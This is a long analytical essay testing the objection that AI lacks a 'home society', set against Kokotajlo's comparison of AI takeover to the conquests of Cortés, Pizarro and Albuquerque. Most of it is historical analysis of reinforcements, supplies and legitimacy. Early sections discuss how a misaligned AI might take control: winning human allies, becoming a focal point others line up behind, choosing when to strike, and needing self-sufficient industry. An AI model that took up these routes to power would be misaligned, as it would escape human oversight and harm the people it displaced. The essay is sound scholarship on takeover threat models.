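# Conquerors without a home society: an objection to comparing AI takeover with colonial conquest

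## The objection and the comparison it answers

In an AI takeover, AI systems gain control over human affairs and people cannot take it back. This could happen without human extinction, if people went on living and working but could no longer overrule the systems that run the world. People who worry about takeover are mostly concerned about misaligned AI, which pursues goals its developers and users did not intend.

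One way to argue that an AI takeover could happen is to find cases in which a small, initially weak party took over a large society. The usual cases are the European conquests of the early sixteenth century. The comparison has spread well beyond AI research. For instance, *The Silicon Conquistadors*, published in E-International Relations, compares humanity facing AI to the Aztecs and the Māori just before European contact.

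Critics reply that the conquerors had a home society and an AI would not. A home society, which historians also call the metropole, is the society a conquering group came from and could draw on. If every Spaniard in Mexico had died, Spain would still have existed. A hostile AI would run on chips, power and supply chains operated by the people it was trying to overpower.

To judge that reply, a reader needs to know what an AI system physically is. A model, such as the one behind a chatbot, is a program whose behaviour depends on a very long list of numbers, called its weights. A training process adjusts the weights repeatedly until the program does well on its training data. The weights are stored in a file, and anyone with that file and enough compute, the processing power of the chips on which AI systems train and run, can run the model. Each running instance is a copy, and many copies can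 run at once from the same weights.

Copying an AI's file takes almost no resources, but running another copy takes a share of a data centre, including its electricity, cooling and the staff who replace what breaks. So a population of AI copies can grow very fast, but only while somebody supplies the machines.

### Three small forces

Daniel Kokotajlo's *Cortés, Pizarro, and Afonso as precedents for takeover* (2020) builds the comparison from three cases. It is a blog post for AI Impacts, a research group that studies how AI may develop, and Kokotajlo says at the top that he is not a historian.

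Hernán Cortés landed in Mexico in 1519 with a few hundred men. He took the Aztec emperor hostage in the Aztec capital, beat a larger Spanish force that had come to arrest him, lost the capital, and retook it in 1521 with an army made up overwhelmingly of local allies. Francisco Pizarro reached the Inca empire in 1532 with even fewer men, ambushed the emperor, and then ruled through puppets while he put down revolts. Afonso de Albuquerque had the narrower aim of taking the ports that controlled trade in the Indian Ocean. He had helped the Portuguese king draw up the plan in 1506, and by Kokotajlo's account he had carried it out by 1513.

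Kokotajlo offered the conquistadors as counterexamples to a particular picture of AI takeover, which he described in a later talk, *Lessons on AI Takeover from the conquistadors*. In that picture, an AI appears in some laboratory with very little money and few resources. It would need god-like intelligence or technology to have a chance of taking over the world, because doing so would require more strength than the rest of the world combined. The conquistadors had a tiny fraction of the resources of the empires they attacked, knew little about those empires beforehand, and spent much of the time fighting one another. Their technology was better, but people with steel armour still died in battle, and the Portuguese sometimes faced enemies with more cannon.

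He guessed, noting that he was not an expert, that skill in strategy and diplomacy made up the difference. He doubted that 500 local warriors could have taken Mexico if Cortés had given them all his equipment, trained them to use it expertly and left, even though they would have known the country far better than the Spaniards. The Spaniards knew whom they could betray and when, which he attributed to experience. Pizarro could learn from Cortés, the Spanish had already conquered the Canary Islands, and the Portuguese had been taking ports and building forts around Africa for over a century.

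In the talk he turned this into a general model, in which military takeover is a diplomatic process of convincing people to obey you. A conqueror wins a battle, gains allies from it, and uses them in the next one, so he doesn't need to be stronger than everyone else at once. He wins people over partly by becoming the obvious person to line up behind, which Kokotajlo calls a Schelling point (an option that people settle on because each expects the others to).

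He drew a correspondingly modest lesson for AI. He imagined a war between two human factions, not between humans and robots, in which the winning side had AI advisers who somehow ended up as the real rulers. *Cortés, AI Risk, and the Dynamics of Competing Conquerors* also gives human allies a part. It considers rival groups of AIs deciding when to strike, and suggests that a group that can count on human support may strike earlier than it otherwise would.

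In the 2020 post, Kokotajlo wrote that all three conquests were "more or less completed without support from home". Spain and Portugal did send reinforcements, but neither came close to fighting as a whole nation, so he regarded these as cases of "non-state entities conquering states, so to speak". He acknowledged that claiming to represent a large state may have been crucial at first in getting Cortés and Pizarro an audience, and that Albuquerque had more reinforcements and support from home than the other two.

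The second qualification weakens Kokotajlo's argument more than it seems to. Readers of the post had objected that Old World diseases, above all smallpox, accounted for much of the conquistadors' success. Kokotajlo at first conceded that his lesson might hold only in times of chaos and disruption, then withdrew the concession after reading three histories of the conquests. One of his replies was that plague and civil war played no part in Albuquerque's success. But Albuquerque, his best case against the disease objection, also had the most help from his home society. The conquerors of Mexico and Peru had less, but there were epidemics in both places. None of the three cases shows a small force winning without help from either disease or its home society.

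### The objection in premises

The comparison supports only one step in the wider case for worrying about AI. In the version that AI Impacts' *Counterarguments to the basic AI x-risk case* examines, one step is that people do not know how to give a powerful AI system the goals they want it to have. Another is that a set of badly motivated superhuman systems, on the scale likely to exist, would be capable of taking control of the future from humans. The conquests bear on the second of these, and so does the objection:

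1. European conquerors succeeded because they could draw on a home society, and without one they would have failed.
2. A misaligned AI would have no home society to draw on. What it needs in order to run is in the hands of the people it would confront.
3. A past case is a guide to a new one only if whatever produced the outcome then is also present now.
4. So the conquests are no guide to whether AI systems could take over.

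In his remark about support from home, Kokotajlo denies premise 1. But "support from home" can mean either help that arrives during the campaign, such as ships, men, powder and money, or what the conquerors brought with them. On the second meaning, his own explanation works against him to some extent, because the experience he credits for their success was accumulated by Spain and Portugal. Their equipment also came from home. In the reader discussion at Understanding AI, a newsletter by the journalist Timothy B. Lee, one reply argues that Europeans brought their cannon and muskets with them, and that a group arriving without modern tools would have needed decades to make guns from scratch. So an expedition that got no help after landing could still depend on its home society for most of what it could do.

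Premise 2 is also ambiguous. An AI system, too, starts out with a great deal that it did not make, since it learns from text that people wrote. If the objection is sound, the system still lacks a place it can rely on once the people around it have turned against it.

The conclusion in line 4 is about evidence, so someone could accept it and still think AI takeover likely on other grounds. Critics often want to make a stronger claim, and that claim varies from critic to critic.

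### Three strengths of the objection

Some critics argue that an AI without a home society could not win. Lee wrote that controlling the world takes manpower, infrastructure and natural resources, and that a rogue AI would start with none of them. In reply to readers, he supposed the AI had a trillion dollars and virtual manpower equal to a million workers, and considered how it might arm itself. A large factory for killer robots would need permits in most of the developed world, and the local authorities would want to meet the chief executive. The people it hired would work out what they were building, and some would report it. On a deserted island, it would first have to build ports and airports, which might take years, and somebody would notice the deliveries. Small secret workshops could make small arms, but a global war also takes heavy equipment that needs larger sites. He acknowledged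 that a superintelligent AI might think of something he couldn't.

Lee was responding to Holden Karnofsky, who argues in *AI could defeat all of us combined*, on the blog Cold Takes, that even AIs with human-level abilities could defeat civilisation if there were enough of them. Karnofsky compares them to a huge and fast-growing group of highly skilled humans on another planet who are trying to bring civilisation down over the internet, and says that if we would worry about those people, we should worry about disembodied AIs too. But those people would have a full home society, with farms and power stations out of our reach, and we could cut their connection without cutting off their food. The objector disputes that the AIs would have anything equivalent.

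A second group of critics could concede that AI would win but deny that its victory would last. Chips fail and power stations need fuel and parts, so an AI that wrecked the economy would fail too. This would remain true until there was what Ajeya Cotra (2026), in *Self-sufficient AI*, calls a self-sufficient AI population, meaning AI systems with the industry needed to keep running and multiplying if every human died. In *How Long Until AI Doesn't Need Humans?*, she told Lee that this would involve factories, mines, chip plants, power plants, and robots to work in all of them. She also said that self-sufficiency seems to be a requirement for AIs to carry out the complete extinction of humanity.

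That is a strong point against extinction but a weaker one against takeover as defined above. An AI that kept people at work would not need to replace them. To conclude that an AI that depends on people could not hold power over them, the critic has to add that people would refuse to do the work or would use their position to take control back.

The remaining version is that an AI would have no reason to try. It comes in two largely unrelated forms. The popular one is an argument from self-interest. A reader commenting at Human Progress asks why a superintelligent AI would want to destroy humanity when it depends on human civilisation for its electricity and the upkeep of its hardware. Like the last argument, this gives an AI a reason not to destroy people, but less reason not to rule them.

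The other form of the objection is that an AI isn't the kind of thing that has interests. The Deep Dish's *AI doom* argues that living things act because they have something to defend, such as their body temperature or blood sugar. It says a language model has nothing like this to defend and loses nothing by its mistakes, so it can only reflect the wants of the people who design and prompt it. If that is true, it would also be true of an AI that owned a continent full of factories, so it isn't really a consequence of lacking a home society. The post also grants that a true general AI would have goals of its own and denies only that current methods lead to one, whereas Kokotajlo's comparison is about systems that do have goals.

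The first two versions of the objection can also support the third. *A framework for thinking about AI power-seeking* points out that classic analyses of AI risk rely heavily on the assumption that AIs could take over very easily and by many different routes. Without that assumption, an AI's choice of whether to try becomes much more complicated. An AI that would probably lose, and would struggle to keep anything it won, may do better by cooperating. On this reading, the lack of a home society would help deter an AI from attempting a takeover, even if it did not make one impossible.

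### What a home society may supply

"Home society" covers several things, and a conqueror might need some of them and do without others. Five seem worth separating.

- Reinforcements are the people who join the conquerors after the start. They need not come from home. Cortés took the survivors of the force that had come to arrest him into his own army, and local allies did most of his fighting. The nearest equivalent for an AI is more running copies.
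- Supplies are weapons, ships, food, tools and the money to buy them. Kokotajlo noted in the discussion after his talk that plunder can pay for both supplies and reinforcements. He also said that perhaps half a dozen to a dozen parties had wandered around the Americas, found little and died, of starvation or something like it, and that this nearly happened to Cortés and Pizarro as well. An AI's supplies would be compute, electricity and repairs.
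- Motive is the reason to go at all, and often the home society is what makes the prize worth having. The Portuguese plan for the Indian Ocean was to cut out the middlemen in the trade between that region and Europe. Without European buyers it would have had little point.
- Legitimacy is the standing to be received, obeyed or bargained with. The claim to speak for a distant king belongs here, whether or not the king had agreed to it. Cortés's expedition was illegal.
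- An independent lineage is a population that reproduces and passes on its skills and loyalties without help from the people it confronts. The long practice in conquest that Kokotajlo credits to the Spanish and Portuguese came to them this way.

The first two can run out in the middle of a campaign. A lineage matters over decades, when the first conquerors have died and need successors who still think of themselves as part of the same group. It also raises the question of which society an AI comes from, which the objection tends to pass over. In Quillette's *AIs Will Be Our Mind Children* (2023), the economist Robin Hanson rejects the picture of AI as an invasion by advanced aliens. He argues that future AIs are "literally our descendants", and that our inherited fear of strange and powerful outsiders is misplaced when we apply it to them. On his view, an AI does have a home society, the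 human one.

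## Reinforcements and supplies in the Iberian conquests

Kokotajlo argued that the conquerors more or less succeeded without support from home. In the same post he described Cortés's troops as "cut off from resupply", while the Aztecs could draw on a large population of their own. Historians have tracked the ships closely enough to show that he was wrong about resupply in Mexico. Peru and the Indian Ocean need separate treatment because outside help played a different part in each.

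### Spaniards at the landing and at the siege

Sources differ on how many men Cortés brought to Mexico in 1519. The anthropologist Ross Hassig (2016) gives about 450 in *Timing and the Conquest of Mexico*. Mexica Podcast's *Cortes Expedition Personnel* collects two other figures. Bernal Díaz, a soldier who later wrote a memoir of the conquest, counted 508 plus about 100 ships' officers and sailors, and Cortés wrote of 550 Spaniards. Cortés left a third of his men at Vera Cruz, a new settlement on the Gulf coast, and took about 300 inland. In September he fought the Tlaxcalans, who had long been at war with the Aztecs, and lost more than 45 Spaniards before the two sides made an alliance. He entered Tenochtitlan, the Aztec capital, in November.

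Cortés got his largest reinforcement from an expedition that the governor of Cuba had sent to bring him back. Pánfilo de Narváez landed with it in April 1520. EBSCO's *Smallpox Kills Thousands of Indigenous Americans* puts his force at some 18 ships, 900 soldiers and about 1,000 slaves and Indigenous people. Cortés left 80 Spaniards in the capital, marched to the coast with 266, and defeated Narváez, in Hassig's view more by bribes and treachery than by fighting. He marched back with about 1,300 men.

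On the night of 30 June the Spaniards fled Tenochtitlan and lost more than 860 men. Díaz, quoted in the mailing-list post *How numerous were Cortes's forces and how diseased the Mexicans?*, put the survivors who reached Tlaxcala at 440. Díaz wrote that Cortés remarked that they were back to the number that had first sailed from Cuba.

Ten months later, on 28 April 1521, Cortés paraded his men before the siege. Camilla Townsend's *Burying the White Gods* (2003) quotes his count of 86 horsemen, 118 crossbowmen and harquebusiers (men with early muskets) and some 700 foot soldiers, about 900 men in all.

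Only 440 Spaniards had reached Tlaxcala, so about half of the 900 must have joined after the flight, apart from any who had stayed in the garrison at Vera Cruz. Many of the 440 had come with Narváez, so the share who landed after Cortés is larger. When the two forces merged, roughly 350 to 400 of the nearly 1,400 Spaniards were from the original expedition. If both groups died at the same rate during the flight, only about 110 to 130 of the survivors had sailed with Cortés, or one in seven or eight of the 900. Narváez's men knew the country less well and may have died faster, which would raise that fraction. Later arrivals therefore made up between half and nine-tenths of the Spaniards at the siege, and probably more than three-quarters.

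### Horses, powder and ships

The equipment changed even more than the headcount. The table's figures for 1519 and 1520 come from Díaz, and those for 1521 come from Cortés's count.

| | On the way to Mexico, 1519 | After the flight, July 1520 | Before the siege, April 1521 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spaniards | 508, and about 100 sailors | 440 | about 900 |
| Horses | 16 | 20 | 86 |
| Crossbows and muskets | 45 | 19 | 118 |
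| Cannon | 14 | none | 18 |

Mexico had no horses before the Spaniards brought them, and the Aztecs made neither iron nor gunpowder. At least 66 of the 86 horses, most of the crossbows and muskets, all the cannon, and the roughly half-ton of powder that Cortés listed with them must therefore have come up from the coast in those ten months.

Hassig explains that armies in central Mexico fought in formation with similar arms, and neither side could easily break the other's line. A few hundred Spaniards with crossbows, muskets and light cannon could break an enemy line from a distance. They were too few to exploit the gap, but thousands of allied warriors could pour through it and turn the enemy's flanks. The guns used up powder in every battle, and more had to come from ships on the Gulf coast, almost three weeks' march away.

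Those ships did not sail all year, because hurricanes made the Gulf very dangerous from June to November. Hassig argues that Cortés planned his campaign around this without telling his allies. The Tlaxcalans would have been ready in early December, when the Mexican war season began after the harvest, but Cortés waited until 28 December, which gave the first ships after the hurricanes time to land men and supplies. In spring he kept fighting past the time when his allies would normally have gone home to farm, because if he had stopped he could probably not have started again until the following January. By the time the fighting reached the city, he was so short of powder that he let one of his men build a catapult, which failed. Hassig thinks that if the battle had lasted even a few weeks longer, it would almost certainly have turned against Cortés.

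Townsend considers the ships more important than any weapons or horses the Spaniards had with them. She counts seven that arrived with men and supplies in mid-1520, three more in early 1521, and another during the siege. The first seven seem to have arrived in months when, according to Hassig, hardly anyone risked the crossing, though he concedes that the conquistadors recorded these arrivals poorly. The two disagree only about when the ships came. Both say Cortés was resupplied before the siege, which fits with his building and manning forts along the road to the sea before he moved against Tenochtitlan.

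He also built 13 brigantines, small ships with sails and oars, to fight on the lake that surrounded the city. Workers cut the timber at Tlaxcala, carried it to the lake basin and dug a canal to float the finished ships. The brigantines, each armed with a cannon, kept Aztec canoes away from the attackers on the causeways and stopped boats from bringing food and water into the city. The timber was local, but the ironwork and sails can only have come from European ships, either the ones Cortés had scuttled in 1519 or later arrivals.

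The Aztecs captured some of this equipment, and their use of it is relevant to Kokotajlo's thought experiment, in which 500 local warriors get all of Cortés's equipment and learn to use it. Townsend writes that the Aztecs quickly put captured lances to use. They made captured crossbowmen either shoot for them or teach them, but the bolts went astray. They had neither the ammunition nor the expertise to fire a captured cannon, so they sank it in the lake. Kokotajlo expected his 500 warriors to fail because they would lack the conquistadors' experience in strategy and diplomacy, but they would also have run out of powder.

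### Cuba as a home society

Most of the help that reached Cortés seems to have come from the Caribbean. Spaniards settled Hispaniola, Cuba and Puerto Rico in the two decades after Columbus, and the governor of Cuba sponsored the voyages to the mainland, according to Macmillan's *Spanish Conquest of the Aztec and Inca Empires*. Grunberg's *Hernán Cortés y el asentamiento español en Nueva España (1519-1528)* describes Cortés's expedition as a private company whose members pooled what they owned and shared the profits. Businessmen in Cuba, including the governor's secretary, got Cortés the command. The expedition also took 200 Indigenous Cubans as porters.

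Spain was much further away, and Hassig notes that in the early colonial period a convoy from there took two to three months to reach Vera Cruz. Cortés sent one ship to Spain in July 1519 to argue his case, knowing that he would need reinforcements, and according to Townsend he was still waiting for an answer during his months in Tenochtitlan. Meanwhile, word of the expedition spread through the islands and ships began to arrive, some of which had set out for other reasons. Francisco de Garay, the governor of Jamaica, had sent men to settle further up the coast, and when that venture collapsed, its ships made for Vera Cruz one after another. One brought more than fifty men and seven horses, who went straight to join Cortés.

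Kokotajlo was right that the Spanish nation did not fight this war. But for Cortés the home society was Cuba at least as much as Spain. The governor of Cuba was his enemy and still ended up supplying most of the army that Cortés led back into Tenochtitlan in June 1520. Cortés needed a Spanish population within reach that had ships, horses and many people seeking a fortune. That population could benefit him without anyone there deciding to support the conquest.

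Narváez's expedition also brought smallpox. Hassig writes that it reached the Valley of Mexico in mid-October 1520 and within a year killed about 40 per cent of the people there and throughout central Mexico. The dead included Cuitlahua, who had just become the Aztec ruler. *The Spanish-Mexica War* recounts that while the disease spread, the Spaniards were regrouping in Tlaxcala and taking in supplies from Vera Cruz. So in Mexico, disease, which Kokotajlo's readers had offered as a rival explanation, was also a result of the Spaniards having colonies nearby. Townsend doubts that smallpox decided the war, since it struck the allies the Spaniards relied on as well as the Aztecs.

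### Tens of thousands of allies

For the assault on Tenochtitlan, Cortés formed three armies, each with about 200 Spaniards and 20,000 to 25,000 allied warriors. More than 250 other men served on the brigantines, according to a letter by Cortés excerpted in Fitch (2004), *Spaniards assault Tenochtitlan*. Hassig estimates that Spaniards made up no more than one per cent of the besiegers, and he thinks Indigenous leaders probably commanded whenever large forces took the field. In *Mexico and the Spanish conquest*, he sees the outcome mainly as a victory of Indigenous peoples over one another, which the Spaniards exploited.

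On his account the Tlaxcalans could have wiped out the expedition when they first fought it, in September 1519. Cortés was nearly out of food, and attrition alone would have defeated him. The Tlaxcalans chose to ally with Cortés because they were losing their war against the Aztecs and had just seen what his weapons did to a formation. In July 1520 they took in the survivors of the flight, who rested for three weeks before fighting again. Texcoco, the second city of the empire, became the Spanish base on the lake after its king fled to Tenochtitlan. During the siege the people of Chalco raided lakeside towns that had not yet made peace with Cortés, as he reported in another part of the letter, included in *Cortes gains more Indian allies* (Fitch, 2004).

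Other historians similarly emphasize the allies' importance. Fernando Cervantes says in Mexico News Daily's *Historian’s book strives to better understand Mexico’s Spanish invaders* that Europeans could not have conquered Mexico or Peru alone with the resources they had. Matthew Restall describes Spanish weapons as a way for a small force to survive until Spanish and Indigenous reinforcements arrived.

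Townsend agrees that without allies the Spaniards would have starved or been defeated by larger forces, but she disagrees with Hassig about why the allies came and stayed. Cortés had burned more than ten Tlaxcalan villages, one of them with over 3,000 houses, and he wrote that the Tlaxcalans made peace to save their homes and families. Townsend also thinks Indigenous leaders understood the significance of the ships connecting the Spaniards to distant lands.

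Townsend's best evidence comes from the siege. The Aztecs captured and sacrificed about forty Spaniards after one defeat, and many of the allies left. The usual explanation for their return is that Aztec priests had promised a great victory within eight days and it did not come. In Cortés's account, messengers from Vera Cruz brought powder and crossbows from a newly landed ship, and then the surrounding peoples returned to his side. Townsend herself shows how Cortés shaped his letters to the king to suit his legal position, but it is harder to see what he gained by placing the ship's arrival before the allies' return.

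If Townsend is right, the allies were not a substitute for reinforcements. The Spaniards needed the allies for numbers and food, and at least some of the allies were watching whether the Spaniards could replace what they lost. Hassig's account supports a similar conclusion for a different reason, since the Tlaxcalans wanted the Spaniards for weapons that were useless without powder from the coast.

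### Would Cortés have won without the ships?

Without further reinforcements and supplies, Cortés almost certainly could not have taken Tenochtitlan in 1521. He had already lost the city once with well over a thousand Spaniards, and he escaped with 440 wounded men and no cannon. Hassig judges that the force and equipment he had in early December 1520 would have been inadequate for a return to the Valley. Even after more men and supplies arrived, Cortés's side won battles inside the city by hiding Spaniards with firearms among the allied soldiers, because Aztec armies still beat the allies when the allies fought alone.

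The Tlaxcalans and their neighbours had been losing to the Aztecs before the Spaniards came. They might eventually have defeated the Aztecs with or without a few hundred Spaniards, but that would not have been a Spanish conquest.

Historians are much more confident of a Spanish victory when they look beyond Cortés's own expedition. Townsend thinks it was inevitable that he "or some other soon-to-follow expedition" would defeat the Aztecs. Hassig thinks Spanish expansion from the Caribbean was probably inevitable too, and that a few years either way would have made little difference. But another expedition could follow only because there were colonies, such as Cuba, to send it, so these views support Kokotajlo less than they might seem to.

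After the capital fell, the Spaniards took the rest of the century to conquer what became New Spain, according to the American Historical Association's *Some interpretive ideas*.

### Pizarro's men and Almagro's

Panama, the Spanish settlement on the isthmus, was the base for the conquest of Peru. Pizarro sailed from there and captured the Inca emperor at Cajamarca in November 1532 with 168 soldiers. The following spring his partner Diego de Almagro joined him with reinforcements usually put at about 150 men. They nearly doubled the force before the Spaniards killed the emperor and marched on Cuzco, the Inca capital.

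Almagro's men arrived months after the capture, so they can't have contributed to it. While the Spaniards waited, the Inca troops nearby seem to have held back, partly for fear of what would happen to the captive emperor. The reinforcements mattered more for the next stage, when the Spaniards had to cross the Andes without an emperor to order people out of their way. Some of the Inca generals also helped them, and it is hard to say whether that help would have been enough for the original 168 men without reinforcements.

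The other test came in 1536, when Manco Inca, whom the Spaniards had installed as a puppet ruler, rebelled and besieged Cuzco. Fewer than 200 Spaniards defended it, along with Indigenous allies. Pizarro sent relief from the coast, but by Kokotajlo's account Manco's forces wiped out four columns of it. They still could not take the city, and Manco withdrew after his followers lost heart.

This episode fits Kokotajlo's claim better than any other in the three campaigns, because the garrison survived although the relief never got through. But the defenders still had some outside help. The four relief columns presumably occupied Inca warriors who could otherwise have joined the siege, and the Spanish had grown numerous enough since Cajamarca to send, and lose, that many columns. Almagro, who had gone south to Chile with several hundred men, also came back in 1537, although he then turned on Pizarro's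 brothers and took Cuzco for himself.

Pizarro's 168 men seized the Inca emperor unaided, but they probably could not have held the empire on their own. Their need for reinforcements is less certain than that of Cortés in Mexico. Pizarro never suffered a defeat like the one that drove Cortés from Tenochtitlan, so new arrivals never rescued his campaign after it had plainly failed. The Inca empire was also going through a civil war and an epidemic when he arrived, and the Spaniards might have lasted for some time by playing its factions against one another.

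### The fleets from Lisbon

Albuquerque had no nearby colony to draw on that was comparable to Spanish Cuba. The nearest large Portuguese population was in Portugal, a voyage around Africa away. In most years the crown sent a fleet from Lisbon in the spring that reached India on the summer monsoon. These fleets brought soldiers, guns and sailors and took spices home.

Albuquerque's hold on the ports depended directly on reinforcements. He took Goa, on India's west coast, early in 1510, but lost it within months when the ruler of Bijapur sent an army to recover it. He retook it in November, after new ships arrived from Portugal. Some of those ships had orders to go on to Malacca, in present-day Malaysia, but Albuquerque kept them for his own attack, much as Cortés later kept the men whom the governor of Cuba sent against him.

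According to Kokotajlo, Albuquerque usually had about a thousand European soldiers, hardly more than Cortés had at the siege of Tenochtitlan, and he too relied on local allies. His opponents were much closer to him in technology, and European mercenaries and Portuguese deserters fought on their side. Kokotajlo thinks that Portuguese ships, armour and cannon were somewhat better. But keeping that advantage required a constant supply of new men and ships, because men died, hulls rotted in the tropics, and every port he captured needed a garrison.

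Of the three commanders' campaigns, Albuquerque's would therefore most clearly have failed without further help. He might have won battles with the ships he already had, but he could not have kept ports thousands of miles apart with a thousand men and no replacements. Unlike the support in Mexico, his came from Portugal itself, on a regular schedule and by order of the king.

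## Motive, legitimacy and a people of one's own

Albuquerque kept receiving reinforcements because Europeans would pay for the spices the fleets brought back. Conquerors in the Americas also relied on their home society for more than ships and men, including their reasons for going.

### Debts, treasure and titles

The Spanish Crown seldom paid for conquests in the Americas, so the conquistadors borrowed. Grunberg notes that Cortés put his own money into the expedition, and Díaz wrote that merchants lent Cortés 4,000 pesos in gold and another 4,000 in goods, secured on his estate. If Cortés had returned to Cuba with nothing, he would have faced his creditors as well as an angry governor. Many of his soldiers owed money for their horses and weapons. By Díaz's account, an ordinary soldier's share of the treasure after Tenochtitlan fell was roughly the price of a crossbow. Cortés sent many of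 the disappointed men to conquer other provinces.

The Crown claimed a "royal fifth" of all treasure. Conquerors who paid it could expect Spanish courts to treat the rest as their property. In 1519 Cortés persuaded his men to give up their shares of the first treasure so that he could send all of it to King Charles with his request for recognition.

The treasure's value depended on where its owner was. At Cajamarca, Pizarro's men melted down the Inca emperor's ransom, and each horseman received about 40 kilograms of gold and 80 of silver. Pizarro's secretary, Francisco de Xerez, recorded that a bottle of wine in the camp cost 60 pesos and a horse averaged 2,500. At those prices, a horseman's whole share of the gold would have bought three or four horses. Debtors went from house to house with a porter carrying gold, looking for the people they owed. The Incas prized gold for their temples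 and rulers but did not use it as money, so the soldiers could spend it only among Spaniards, and few Spaniards in Peru had anything to sell. Some men took their shares back to Spain, including Juan García Pizarro, a free Black soldier, who went home rich.

Titles worked in a similar way. In a 1529 contract, the Crown made Pizarro governor and captain-general of Peru for life, with a salary he was to draw from the country once he had conquered it. The Crown also made gentlemen of the companions who had stayed with him on an earlier, failed voyage. These honours cost Charles almost nothing, and they mattered because other Spaniards respected them. They could also divide the conquerors. Pizarro's partner Almagro got much less from the contract and resented it, and their quarrel ended in a civil war. Pizarro's side executed Almagro in 1538, and Almagro's followers murdered Pizarro in 1541.

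Conquerors needed a motive, and for Spaniards it was largely a better position in Spanish society. But people can have reasons to conquer without a distant society to reward them. The Tlaxcalans fought because their neighbours were defeating them. So the lack of a home society doesn't by itself rule out a motive for an AI, though whether AI systems would have motives of their own is a separate question.

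### Permission before and after

Pizarro got the Crown's permission in advance because the governor of Panama had tried to call off his second expedition. In 1527 the expedition was waiting on an island off the Pacific coast, in bad conditions, when a ship brought the governor's orders to abandon the voyage. By tradition only thirteen men stayed with Pizarro. He then went to Spain and dealt with the Crown directly. On 26 July 1529 the queen signed a contract at Toledo that authorised him to conquer and govern Peru, so no governor of Panama could call him back again.

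Cortés had much weaker written authorization. In October 1518 Diego Velázquez, the governor of Cuba, gave him written orders, the *Instrucciones*. Velázquez's supporters on the expedition later insisted that these allowed Cortés only to trade. Velázquez couldn't have allowed much more, because he was still waiting for Spain to give him the right to conquer and settle.

Cortés found a way around both problems in the summer of 1519. His supporters founded the town of Vera Cruz and chose its council. Cortés resigned the command that Velázquez had given him, and the council made him captain and chief justice in the king's name. Under Castilian custom a town could answer directly to the monarch, so Cortés could claim royal authority that had not come through Cuba. Velázquez's supporters were furious and objected that the whole expedition should have had a say.

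The council then wrote to the monarchs, in the first of the letters printed in Cortés's *Cartas de relación*, his reports from Mexico. It supposed that Velázquez had already told them about the new land, and gave its own version. Late in the same year Velázquez wrote to a royal judge on Hispaniola and asked him to tell the monarchs what Cortés had done. The historian Joaquín García Icazbalceta published this complaint as *Carta de Diego Velázquez al licenciado Figueroa*. Cortés and Velázquez both took their dispute over Mexico to the same king.

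Charles took a long time to decide. In December 1521, after Cortés had captured the Aztec capital, a royal official named Cristóbal de Tapia landed with a sealed order to take over the government. Cortés's representatives met him near the coast, treated the order with great reverence, and refused to carry it out until they had appealed to the king. Tapia left. In October 1522, fourteen months after the city fell, Charles named Cortés governor and captain-general.

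Cortés's new standing lasted only as long as King Charles wanted it to. Within four years Charles had suspended him as governor and sent a judge to investigate him. In 1529 the king made him captain-general again but never gave him back the civil government.

The Crown also wanted a legal case against the people its subjects attacked. From 1513, expeditions were supposed to read out the Requerimiento, or "requirement", a text by the jurist Juan López de Palacios Rubios. The reader told his listeners that the pope had granted their lands to the Spanish monarchs. If they refused to submit to the Church and the Crown, the Spaniards would make war on them and enslave them, and the fault would be their own. A notary recorded the reading. Spaniards sometimes read the text in Spanish to people who did not know the language, or from too far away to be heard. It can hardly have persuaded many listeners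 to submit, and its real audience was other Spaniards. Even within Europe, England and France disputed the pope's grant.

Cortés made a similar argument in his second letter to Charles. He reported that Moctezuma, the Aztec emperor he was holding hostage, had accepted Charles as his rightful lord. If so, the Aztecs who later drove the Spaniards out were rebels, and a war against them was lawful. Many historians doubt that Moctezuma said any such thing.

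Cortés therefore won without royal approval, but he probably needed some prospect of it. Narváez had called Cortés's men traitors for reporting to the king instead of to Velázquez. Hundreds of Narváez's soldiers then had to decide whether to serve a man who might be hanged. Since the king had said nothing, they could hope he would side with Cortés, and Cortés's letters and gifts made that hope more reasonable.

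### The revolt of Gonzalo Pizarro

A conqueror who had already won could still lose everything if the Crown turned against him, as Gonzalo Pizarro, Francisco's half-brother, did in Peru between 1544 and 1548.

The dispute was over encomiendas, grants that gave a Spaniard the labour and tribute of an Indigenous community. In 1542 Charles issued the New Laws, which barred the conquerors' heirs from inheriting these grants. People who had taken part in the feud between Pizarro's and Almagro's followers were to lose theirs at once, and in Peru that could mean almost anyone. A viceroy, Blasco Núñez Vela, arrived in 1544 to enforce the laws, and the Spanish settlers rallied to Gonzalo. The viceroy's own judges arrested him and put him on a ship, but he got free and raised an army. Gonzalo's men killed him in battle near Quito in January 1546.

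By then Gonzalo held Peru, and his fleet, under Pedro de Hinojosa, held Panama, the usual route for any force coming from Spain. According to the introduction to a chronicle of these wars at Project Gutenberg, Gonzalo's best commander, Francisco de Carvajal, wanted him to make himself king, create nobles, marry an Inca princess, grant encomiendas in perpetuity, and pass laws to protect the Indigenous population. The plan was to win over both peoples so that he could resist any attack from outside. In the terms used here, Carvajal wanted Gonzalo to replace the home society's legitimacy with his own. Gonzalo liked the idea but didn't act on it, and continued to seek the Crown's recognition as governor.

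The Crown sent a priest, Pedro de la Gasca, with almost no troops but full powers to negotiate. He reached Panama in the summer of 1546. Prescott's nineteenth-century *History of the Conquest of Peru* describes his methods. Gasca had a Dominican friar carry manifestoes into Peru announcing the end of the New Laws and a free pardon for everyone who returned to obedience. He wrote to the bishops and the town councils. Hinojosa had scruples about changing sides, so Gasca tried to win over the officers around him, and several of the leading men in Panama and in the fleet offered to join Gasca. He also asked the authorities in Guatemala and Mexico to cut off all contact with the rebels. In November Hinojosa and the other captains handed over the fleet, which gave Gasca control of the sea without a fight.

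Gonzalo was still a formidable general. At Huarina in October 1547, about 480 of his men defeated a royal force of about 1,000. The following April he faced Gasca's main army at Jaquijahuana, near Cuzco, with 900 men against 1,600. There was hardly any fighting. About 800 of his men deserted or surrendered, and only 15 died. Gasca's side beheaded Gonzalo the next day.

The simplest reading is that Gonzalo's followers had only ever held their estates as subjects of the king. If they won with Gonzalo, their title would depend on his keeping power, whereas by going back to the king they could keep their property under a law that every other Spaniard accepted. But the revolt isn't a clean test of legitimacy, because besides offering legal standing, Gasca withdrew the laws that had started the revolt, so many rebels had already got what they were fighting for. By 1548 he also had the larger army,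 and soldiers often desert a side they expect to lose. Still, the balance of force was heavily against him when he landed in Panama, and he built up that army largely from people who had been on Gonzalo's side or could have joined it.

The revolt also doesn't show that a conqueror couldn't have created legitimacy of his own, because nobody tried Carvajal's plan. The closest parallel in Mexico was never carried out either. In 1566 royal judges prosecuted the brothers Alonso and Gil González de Ávila and others for plotting to overthrow the government and crown Cortés's son, the second marquess. The judges had the Ávila brothers beheaded, and no revolt followed.

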